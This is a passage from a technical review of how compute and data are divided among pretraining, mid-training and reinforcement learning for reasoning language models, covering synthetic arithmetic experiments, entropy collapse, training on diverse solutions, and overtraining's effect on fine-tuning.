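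Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the causal mechanism. The simplest candidate explanation is that mid-trained models produce more mixed groups, though Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. One way to test this on the IBM models would be to train the original and mid-trained versions on separate sets of RL problems, chosen so that both start with the same pass rate, and see whether the mid-trained version still learns more.

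## Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning in a synthetic experiment

Even when developers publish all their data, as with Olmo 3, nobody can list exactly which problems a model has learned to solve from trillions of tokens. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems. They knew how many operations each problem needed and which kinds of problem the model had seen at every stage. Because the model was small, they could also vary the split of a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL.

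The model has 100 million parameters, 80 times fewer than Granite-3.3. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions and nothing else.

### Problems with a known number of steps

The program starts from a dependency graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity is calculated from the first. The program fills in the numbers and then words the problem in one of three contexts: animals in a zoo, schools in a city, or a film festival. The same graph can appear as a problem about lions or about teachers. The number of arithmetic operations measures the difficulty.

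One of the study's problems, slightly reworded, goes like this:

- Westhaven has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools.
- Brightford has 3 elementary schools, 2 public high schools, and as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds.
- Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. It has 2 more elementary schools than public high schools, and 22 schools in total.

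Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x public high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

A solution counts as correct only if every step is right. A parser turns the model's text back into a graph and checks that each quantity has the right value and comes from the right earlier quantities. Extra steps don't count against the solution. In the example, Brightford also has 2 public high schools, so a model that copied the number from the wrong city would get the right answer by luck, but its solution would count as incorrect. All the pass@k scores below follow this rule.

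### The edge of competence

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards, the model could solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts, but only some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then compared GRPO runs that each used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had never trained on. When the RL problems were too easy or too hard, the reward stopped rising early. RL on any of the ranges raised pass@1 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but never pass@128.

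That last result is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves almost everything in 128 attempts has little room to improve on pass@128. Still, it helps explain why researchers disagree about whether RL teaches anything new. Those who test on familiar kinds of problems tend to find that RL only makes the model more reliable, while those who test just beyond that range find new abilities.

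Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence", the problems it usually fails but sometimes solves. Most of the pattern follows from the fact that GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts that include both successes and failures. With six rollouts per problem, a pass rate of 1% produces such a group about 6% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the figure falls to 0.6%, so RL has almost nothing to learn from the problem, even though a pass@128 of 12% can make it look solvable.

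They recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves in several, and repeating the selection as it improves. Runwal and colleagues filtered their mathematics problems similarly, but only for a mid-trained model.

The edge also depends on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in the pretraining data and kept the RL stage fixed. More hard problems always gave a better final model, but RL added the most when they made up about a fifth of the data. At that share, RL raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When hard problems made up half the data, RL added less because the model could already do more. A small gain from RL can therefore mean that the earlier training was good, so the gain alone is a poor measure of how well mid-training prepared a model.

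### How much earlier exposure a new context needs

The same set-up can test whether RL transfers a skill to an unfamiliar context. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a small share of school problems with only 2 operations. They then ran RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at every level of difficulty.

When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve harder school problems. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had already learned long calculations from the zoo problems, so it needed only basic exposure to school problems before RL could teach it to use those calculations there.

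One per cent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, enough for a large number of very simple problems about schools. The study did not test any share between 0.1% and 1% or vary the size of the corpus, so it can't show whether the model needs a certain proportion of these examples or a certain number. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the same proportion would be 100 billion tokens, while the same number of examples would take perhaps 100 million.

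The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. In a separate experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but ranged from 2 to 20 operations. The skill carried over strongly, even when RL included no school problems, whereas the same share of simple problems had not been enough.

When the only school problems in pretraining were simple ones, making up 1% of the data, RL needed some school problems too. Raising their share of the RL data to 10% added more than 76 points to pass@128 on school problems, and further increases added little. RL on school problems alone left performance on zoo problems stable. This is only mild evidence against forgetting during RL, because both contexts use the same arithmetic.

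### Five ways to spend the same compute

In the main experiment, every run started from the same model, pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on worked solutions. Problems with 11 to 14 operations made up 80% of this data, and the other 20% came from the pretraining range to limit forgetting. RL used the same mix of problems, so the two stages differed in how the model learned.

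Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven budgets, from about 1 billion to 20 billion tokens' worth of compute. At 2.1 billion, the five splits were as follows:

| Split | Mid-training tokens | RL steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training only | 2.10 billion | 0 |
| Light RL (20%) | 1.68 billion | 20 |
| Medium RL (50%) | 1.05 billion | 50 |
| Heavy RL (80%) | 0.42 billion | 80 |
| RL only | 0 | 100 |

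On problems with 11 to 14 operations, light RL gave the best pass@1 at every budget, but the differences were small. At the lowest budget, all five splits averaged roughly 50% to 55%. Mid-training's good results here are unsurprising, since it used complete solutions to the same kind of problem as the test. A short period of RL then made the model more reliable.

Problems with 15 to 20 operations are a better test, because no training stage included them. Heavy RL gave the best pass@1 on these problems at every budget. In the study's headline result, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone on them by 10.8 percentage points. This gain must be in pass@128, because average pass@1 was about 10% even at the largest budget.

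On the hardest problems, heavy RL with some mid-training had the best pass@128 at a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but from 8.4 billion upwards RL alone solved the most problems in 128 attempts. A little mid-training let RL skip the early steps in which it rarely finds a correct answer, and skipping them matters less in a long run. Heavy RL with some mid-training still had the best pass@1 at every budget.

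Mid-training also benefited from worked solutions that a program wrote at almost no cost and with every step correct, an advantage the compute budget doesn't include. For real mathematics, someone has to write such solutions or generate them with a stronger model, whereas RL needs only the final answers.

### Checking the compute formula

To compare the stages, Zhang and colleagues convert RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

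$$T_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

Here N is the number of problems, r the number of rollouts per problem (6), and L the length of each prompt and response together (2,048 tokens). The factor 5/3 is the ratio of operations per token in RL to those in ordinary training. For a model with P parameters, a forward pass takes about 2P operations per token and a backward pass 4P, so ordinary training takes 6P. RL takes 2P to generate each token, 2P to run a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6P for the update, for a total of 10P.

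The main text compares mid-training on 1 billion tokens with 100 steps of RL at 1,024 problems per step. Putting the RL figures into the formula gives

$$\tfrac{5}{3} \times 102{,}400 \times 6 \times 2{,}048 \approx 2.1 \text{ billion tokens},$$

which is twice the stated budget. The appendix has consistent pairs. It matches 1.05 billion tokens with 50 steps of RL, and 2.10 billion with 100 steps. The likeliest explanation is that one of the two numbers in the main text is a slip. The figures would also agree if L were 1,024, the limit for the response alone, but the study states 2,048.

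The paper doesn't make clear which compute budget the headline comparison used. If the RL-only run had twice the compute of the others, the combined recipe's better result is more striking; if the budgets were equal, the comparison stands as reported. The main conclusion doesn't depend on which budget was used, because the appendix shows the same pass@1 pattern at all seven budgets, with consistent step counts.

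More generally, the formula overestimates RL compute by treating every rollout as if it had the maximum length. Real responses are often shorter, so RL probably used less compute than its nominal share. Measured in hours, however, RL's share would be larger, because a model generates a response one token at a time but can train on a whole text at once. For a developer who pays by the hour, the best split probably includes less RL than these results suggest.

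*Reproduction logbook*, an entry in a reproducibility challenge at the ICML 2026 conference, confirmed the 10.8-point result from the released data and figures. It trained no models, so this check rules out a reporting error but doesn't repeat the experiment. It rejected the paper's separate claim that rewarding correct intermediate steps improves results. The paper reports gains of about 3 to 5 points in pass@128 on the hardest problems, but the logbook cites a released table in which pass@128 falls from 43% to 3% or less. Someone would have to rerun the training to find out which is right.

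### Narrow mixes and small models

The mid-training mix was narrow, with four fifths of it in a band of four difficulty levels, and this helped because the RL problems came from the same band. The result agrees with the OctoThinker trials, in which short solutions prepared Llama best when their questions resembled those used in RL. But every test in the synthetic study used the same family of problems, so the study could not detect over-specialisation. Tests on other kinds of problems might have found a loss like the one from Olmo 3's lopsided mix, which raised scores in mathematics but lowered them by more on general questions.

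Larger experiments on narrow mixes provide less evidence about RL. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) mid-trained Qwen3-8B-Base 160 times on about 1.5 billion tokens, varying each subject's share of the data and using five random seeds per mix. Only 50 of its 630 training runs used RL, for 200 steps each, and the paper reports their results as a secondary observation.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from the synthetic study that, in general, mid-training supplies missing skills and RL then combines them. The experiment on school problems supports this, although the missing skill there came from pretraining. The five-way split supports it less well, because the model could already add, subtract, multiply and divide by the end of pretraining, and mid-training only gave it practice at longer chains. Mid-training can therefore help RL without teaching any new basic skill.

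This model differs most from a real language model in its pretraining data, which contained only arithmetic problems, each with a correct solution in the same format. For this reason, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which reuses the task, treats it as a separate case from real-world pretraining. A model pretrained on web pages may need mid-training just to start writing out its reasoning, as Llama did, so the best share for mid-training could be much larger than 20%. Runwal and colleagues' results without mid-training give some support to this.

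The experiment's small scale also limits its findings. A twentyfold increase in the budget raised average pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations by only a few points, and a model with more than 100 million parameters might have gained more from it. At the largest budget, mid-training alone used 20 billion tokens, twice as many as pretraining, whereas real mid-training is at most about a sixth the size of pretraining.

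The direction of the findings should carry over to other models and tasks better than the numbers. RL needs some successes to reinforce, whatever the size of the model, and imitation can produce them with little compute. The 20/80 split, the 1% threshold and the range of 11 to 14 operations are specific to this model and task.

### Compute allocation in later studies

Other groups have since studied how to divide compute between RL and the training before it, though mostly with pretraining instead of mid-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move was right.

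They summarise 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in one formula for the share of puzzles solved:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, N its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute used for RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of that compute. The first term is the model's level at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Lower loss was associated with a higher level at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and more pretraining tokens with a larger g.

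In chess, earlier training made the score rise faster during RL, in addition to raising the starting score in Khatri and colleagues' curve. For the 20-million-parameter model, the only one with runs long enough to fit a full curve, lower pretraining loss was also associated with a higher ceiling. Pretraining loss was a better predictor of scores after a lot of RL than of scores before it.

The best share for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Extrapolating across model sizes gave about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. The extrapolation is probably biased toward RL at large budgets, because the formula has no ceiling and assumes that every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain.

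The shares apply only to pass@1. For the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that RL alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems at large budgets. The choice of RL problems may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues mostly used problems at the edge of the model's competence, while the chess puzzles covered a wide range of difficulty. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened the model's existing preference for wrong moves.

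Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work on text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematics and the rest from Olmo 3's data, and applied SFT and RL to 14 checkpoints from that training. More training again led to a higher score after RL and a steeper rise during RL. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to mid-training because its data resembles a mid-training mix.

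Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a theoretical model that makes a series of T yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, though some of the labels are wrong. RL gives a reward only if all T decisions are right. If each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is $P^T$. For six decisions, that is about 5% when P is 0.6 and 53% when P is 0.9. RL therefore begins with a long period of little improvement, and doing some SFT first shortens it. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K.

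SFT here plays the same role as worked solutions in the arithmetic experiment, and the best recipe again used both SFT and RL. When Patel and colleagues divided compute among pretraining, SFT and RL, the best split always gave pretraining the most. RL's share rose with the budget at first, then fell because longer SFT also lowered the error that RL eventually reached. Noisier labels shifted the best split towards RL. A developer with excellent worked solutions should therefore put more compute into SFT, and one with unreliable solutions but a reliable checker should put more into RL. The theory models each stage with a single-layer network, so it can indicate which way to shift the split but not what the split should be.

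Two other studies hold different things fixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL from a series of pretraining checkpoints. It ran each method until it stopped improving, so its results show what each can achieve with enough compute, not the best use of a limited budget. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch through pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and RL. According to Shen and colleagues, *EvoLM* found that gains from post-training can level off as pretraining and RL compute increase.

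An error in the split may not matter much. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fitted a formula for dividing compute between general pretraining and specialised continued pretraining, and found a range of splits whose loss was within 0.005 of the best. But the paper measured loss before any RL, so the range of good splits could be narrower once RL is included.

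## Diverse solutions before reinforcement learning, entropy and exploration

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) varied how many ways of solving each problem a model learned before RL, whereas the compute studies varied how much training it had. RL can only reinforce what the model samples, so a model that knows several valid methods gives RL more to reinforce. The model may have to learn these methods before RL, because RL usually lowers entropy and makes a model's answers more alike.

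### Several solutions to the same problem

The methods come from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to mathematical problem solving. RRV and colleagues described 64 approaches, such as working backwards, breaking a problem into parts, or starting with a similar problem. For each problem and approach, they made the data like this:

1. They gave the model a description of the approach and four problems solved that way.
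2. The model wrote 128 solutions to the new problem.
3. A program discarded the solutions with a wrong final answer.
4. A reward model scored how closely the rest followed the approach, and the best one went into the training set.

The method produced up to 64 correct solutions for each of 7,112 GSM8K problems. Separate models were trained on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 solutions per problem. Each model learned from solutions it had written itself, so the method, unlike OctoThinker's long traces, doesn't need a stronger model to copy.

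The method needs a lot of sampling. The full set of 64 approaches took about 60 million sampled solutions, while each RL run that followed generated fewer than 300,000. GSM8K solutions are short, but a comparison at equal compute would still have given plain RL a much longer run.

The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The added stage was SFT on questions and answers with no general text, so it is mid-training only in the loose sense that it came before RL. GRPO then ran on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. One baseline skipped the SFT stage and began with RL, while the other first trained on data from STaR, an older method in which a model learns from one self-written solution per problem.

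### Why a choice of methods could help

At some points in a solution, the next token decides the method. A model that has learned one method gives nearly all the probability to one token, while a model that has learned several divides it. RRV and colleagues derive how much a single update changes the probability π of the token the model sampled:

$$\Delta\pi \approx \eta A\,\pi\Big[(1-\pi)^2 + \sum_{j}\pi_j^2\Big]$$

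Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the sum covers all other tokens. If the sampled token had a probability of 99%, its probability changes by at most 0.0002 × ηA. If two tokens had 50% each, the change is 0.25 × ηA, and with 16 equally likely tokens it is 0.06 × ηA. A model that has settled on one method therefore barely changes when RL rewards or penalises that choice.

The derivation also covers failed attempts. When an update lowers the probability of one method, most of the lost probability goes to the other established methods rather than to thousands of irrelevant tokens. For example, if algebra fails, working backwards becomes more likely.

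The argument is sound, but it covers only updates to the dominant token. If the confident model samples its 1% alternative and succeeds, the same formula gives a change of 0.02 × ηA, about a hundred times larger. The main obstacle is therefore that a confident model rarely tries anything else. The formula also doesn't guarantee that variety survives RL. The update is largest when two options are equally likely, so a model could quickly drop one of them.

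### What RL did with the variety

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct solutions each problem's set effectively contains.

| Solutions per problem | Vendi Score | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain RL) | – | 11.1 | 16.9 | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 47.4 | 43.0 |
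| 4 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 17.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 44.1 |
| 16 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 18.4 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 32 | 24.2 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 40.6 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The model with 16 solutions per problem finished 1.5 points ahead of plain RL in pass@1 and 3.9 points ahead in pass@64. It was the only model here whose coverage did not fall during RL.

The study's claim of consistent improvement is too strong, though. Models trained on 2, 4 or 8 solutions per problem ended with lower coverage than plain RL. The STaR model, trained on one solution per problem, reached a pass@64 of 45.7 after RL, higher than four of the six models trained on varied solutions.

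RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 solutions worked best because this matched the number of rollouts, which let each group of rollouts include most of the approaches. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 8 rollouts, 8 solutions gave the best results on three of four benchmarks. But a simple calculation doesn't favour an exact match. If a model chooses evenly among 16 approaches, 16 rollouts include about 10 of them on average. If it chooses among 8, the same number of rollouts includes about 7, a larger share. Chance could also explain the pattern, because the error bars come from testing each trained model three times and don't measure variation between training runs.

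In the table, the models with more varied solutions also saw more data. Every model took 444 training steps, but the batches grew with the number of solutions, so the 64-solution model saw 32 times as many examples as the 2-solution model. A separate experiment fixed the total at 7,408 examples. One model trained on a single solution to each of 7,408 problems, and the other on 16 solutions to each of 463 problems. After RL, the second was about 7% better in relative terms, and it led at every value of k. This is the study's best evidence that variety helps, but the reward model had selected the 16 solutions while the single ones came from ordinary sampling, so their quality may have differed.

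Training on varied approaches helped only when the final answers were right. Models trained on the same approaches with wrong answers did worse than plain RL on all six benchmarks, and adding more approaches made them worse still. Gandhi and colleagues, however, had found that on Countdown, examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Their examples came from a much stronger model, so the steps may have been useful even when the result was wrong, whereas when a 3-billion-parameter model gets a school problem wrong, its method is often wrong too.

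RL also led the 16-solution model to combine approaches more often. GPT-4o-mini judged one solution to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and the share using more than one approach rose from 23% before RL to 57% afterwards. Combining approaches did not always produce a correct answer. In the study's example, about colouring the corners of an octagon, the RL-trained model restates the question, splits it into steps and tries an analogy, but arrives at a probability of 35/128 instead of the correct 115/256.

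Sampling 16 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, produced less varied data (a Vendi Score of 11.0), and training on it led to lower pass@64 after RL. The limit of 3,072 tokens per response during RL may have hurt the trained model's performance, because its answers were long and repetitive. The OctoThinker runs showed that a model trained on long traces can need a different length schedule.

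### A curve between entropy and performance

The Vendi Score describes the training data, not the trained model's uncertainty. The main source on the link between a model's entropy and its performance is *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They ran RL on mathematics and code from 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with nothing in the objective to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy fell sharply and then approached zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

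A simple curve fitted these runs closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is the score on held-out problems, H is the entropy on training problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and data set. As entropy falls, the score rises. At zero entropy, $e^{H}$ equals 1 and the score reaches its ceiling, b − a. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the curve gives:

| Entropy | Predicted score |
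|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33.6% |
| 0.3 | 43.0% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |

In this example, more RL could never take the model past 50%. When fitted to the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the final mathematics scores of the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 points.

The ceiling in the formula does not depend on starting entropy, so the formula doesn't imply that a model should start RL with as much entropy as possible. Two models on the example curve that start at entropies of 0.6 and 0.3 would gain 16 and 7 points, respectively, and both would finish at 50%. By this formula, mid-training raises the ceiling only if it changes a or b. Cui and colleagues found that both constants vary with model size and training data, but they did not compare mid-training mixes.

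They also explain why entropy falls. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\ \pi A\big),$$

where Cov is the covariance across the tokens the model could choose. Entropy falls when the tokens that RL rewards are mostly ones that the model already favoured. Take two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Rewarding the common one until it reaches 92% lowers the entropy to 0.28, while raising the rare one to 12% increases it to 0.37. In practice, a model's likeliest answers are right more often than its unusual ones, so the first kind of update dominates. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also found that updates lowering entropy consistently outweighed those raising it.

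This suggests restraining the few tokens with the highest covariance. One method, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the software's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did. It also raised the average score from 38.6 under plain GRPO to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The plateau under plain GRPO was therefore not a fixed limit of the base model.

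### Better scores without lower entropy

Cui and colleagues say that their curve may not be universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other models or with training data the model did not generate. The curve also describes only runs in which nothing controls entropy. Jin and colleagues held entropy steady in one run, and accuracy still rose.

Their other runs show how loosely entropy and accuracy are connected. All of them start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the averages cover five mathematics benchmarks:

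| RL method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Extra credit for uncertain tokens | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Learning only from wrong answers | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Learning only from correct answers | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

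Final entropy varied by a factor of 60 across runs, but average accuracy stayed within about 3 points. Coverage, measured by pass@64, depended more on entropy. The three runs that kept their entropy had the highest coverage, while learning only from correct answers left coverage slightly below the original model's 68.4. However, an entropy of 0.88 gave no more coverage than 0.31.

Lower entropy can even help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model only for low entropy, without telling it which answers were correct, and reports better reasoning. This can work when a model's most likely answer is usually right, because greater confidence makes it give that answer more consistently, but it can't teach the model to solve problems it usually gets wrong.

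### Variety of method and noise

A model can have high entropy because it spreads probability over several valid methods or over several wrong tokens. Only the first kind gives RL something useful to reinforce, and average entropy doesn't distinguish the two.

If a model chooses evenly among four methods at one token of a 200-token solution and is certain everywhere else, the entropy at that token is ln 4, or 1.39, but the average is only 0.007. Slight uncertainty about every token could easily produce an average of 0.1 without adding any new methods. Average entropy over all tokens could therefore miss most of the variety in methods that the diverse-solutions study was designed to add.

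Training on several solutions should create this kind of uncertainty at the right places. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, explains why. Supervised training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data. If four methods are equally common in the data, the model with the lowest loss gives each a probability of 25%, whereas in RL a model can earn full reward by always using one of them.

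*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that connect or direct reasoning steps, such as "first", "because" and "however", and when a model checked or corrected its work. The paper proposed giving extra credit to uncertain tokens during RL. When Jin and colleagues tested a method that does this, entropy fell slightly lower than under plain GRPO, as the table above shows. This is probably because rewarding an uncertain choice makes the model more certain of it the next time.

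*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the clipping limits and found that performance dropped both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too high, since a model that writes almost at random rarely produces a useful solution. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. One of the 64 approaches in the diverse-solutions study has a similar weakness. It only tells the model to write with determination and hope, which changes the wording, and probably the Vendi Score, without adding a new way to solve the problem.

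Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, use entropy to decide which tokens to train with RL. Most tokens in their mathematical text had low entropy, and the model learned these by ordinary next-token prediction. For a selected minority, the model wrote reasoning before guessing the next token and was rewarded if the guess matched the text. During training, the selection shifted from easy tokens to high-entropy ones, while the target reasoning length fell from 800 tokens to 160.

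Training on the easy tokens as well as the uncertain ones still mattered. Without ordinary next-token prediction, the accuracy of the model based on Qwen3-14B fell from 59.1% to 42.4%, a larger drop than from removing either the shift in difficulty or the length target.

The model also did better after RL with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems, scoring 64.3% compared with 54.2% for Qwen3-14B without the extra stage. Shorter answers may account for part of this gap. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3-14B, which tends to reason at length, scored only 12.8% before GRPO.

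Rewarding an exact match can also penalise good alternatives. In one of the study's examples, the model has to guess the next word after "is the" in a sentence about the probability that students can leave a row without passing each other. The text continues with "probability", so the answer "same" counts as wrong, although it could reasonably continue the sentence. Points where several continuations are valid tend to have high entropy. RL on these tokens may therefore remove some of the variety that RRV and colleagues tried to add. Tian and colleagues report accuracy and response length, which aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

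### Starting entropy and how fast it falls

Even if mid-training determines how much entropy a model has at the start, the RL settings strongly affect how fast it disappears. Jin and colleagues began every run from the same model, with an entropy of about 0.37, and changed only the number of updates per batch of rollouts:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
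|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |

Making more updates on each batch slightly raised accuracy but reduced coverage. With four updates, raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% reversed the trend, and entropy rose to 0.539. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that more updates made entropy collapse faster, though in its runs this generally led to worse test results. It found that sampling temperature strongly affects initial entropy. A developer can therefore raise starting entropy without new mid-training by raising the temperature, but this makes unlikely tokens more common, including bad ones as well as good ones.

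A narrow mid-training mix might still leave too little entropy for RL. To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one base model on narrow and broad mixes, apply the same RL to each, and record entropy before and throughout the RL run. Neither RRV and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues did this. The closest measurements come from Runwal and colleagues, whose models became more confident after mid-training but learned more from RL. In Olmo 3, the model with DPO had lower entropy but higher pass@k than the one without it.

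The simple version of the claim therefore looks wrong, since a fall in entropy before RL can mean a model has stopped making mistakes. STaR's results also count against it. Training on one solution per problem left pass@64 unchanged at 46.3, and the model then kept more of its coverage through RL than the original model did.

The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that a narrow mix does harm when it removes correct methods the model would otherwise have tried. In the comparison of 463 problems with 7,408, the model that could use more methods did better after RL despite being trained on far fewer problems. Before starting RL, a developer could sample many answers to each problem and count the distinct methods that lead to a correct one. This count would be a better guide than the model's average entropy to the correct methods that RL can reinforce.

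## Overtrained OLMo checkpoints and the loss of plasticity

The amount of earlier training, as well as the choice of data, can affect how well a model learns from later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a checkpoint with more pretraining could perform worse after fine-tuning than an earlier checkpoint from the same run, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Later work traces much of this effect to learning-rate decay, which matters here because mid-training usually ends with the learning rate at its lowest point.

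### More pretraining, worse fine-tuned model

Springer and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They took six checkpoints, from 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on the same data. In one set of runs, the models learned to imitate the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a collection of preferred and rejected assistant answers. Another set used 200,000 instructions and responses sampled from TULU, and a third used LLaVA, a method that teaches a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the skill they were teaching.

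The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on about 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares models' answers to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of models with half as much pretraining. After fine-tuning with LLaVA, image scores kept rising with extra pretraining, but the model lost more of its general abilities, and its final score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

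These losses are small, and the evidence for them is limited. The decline begins above 2.5 trillion tokens, and only one of the six OLMo-1B checkpoints was trained on more than that. That checkpoint also had the lowest learning rate, because all six came from a single run in which the rate was falling. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is unsurprising if the effect depends on the number of tokens per parameter, since a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to match the smaller model at 2.5 trillion. AlpacaEval measures answer quality, not whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that overtrained models are harder to make safe.

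### The same change does more damage

To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Every run lowered its learning rate all the way to zero. They then added random noise to the finished weights, scaled so that models of the same size received the same disturbance however long they had trained, and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. The results fit together like this:

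1. More pretraining lowers the perplexity of the undisturbed model, by less and less.
2. The damage from a fixed amount of noise grows with every increase in pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity.
3. At first the model improves faster than the damage grows, so the disturbed model still gets better with more pretraining.
4. Past some number of tokens the damage grows faster, and the disturbed model gets worse.

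Adding more noise makes the turning point come earlier. Random noise contains no new knowledge, so a conflict between old and new knowledge can't be the cause.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. How far the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so the longer-trained models lost more from changes of about the same size. A higher learning rate moved the turning point earlier, just as adding more noise had.

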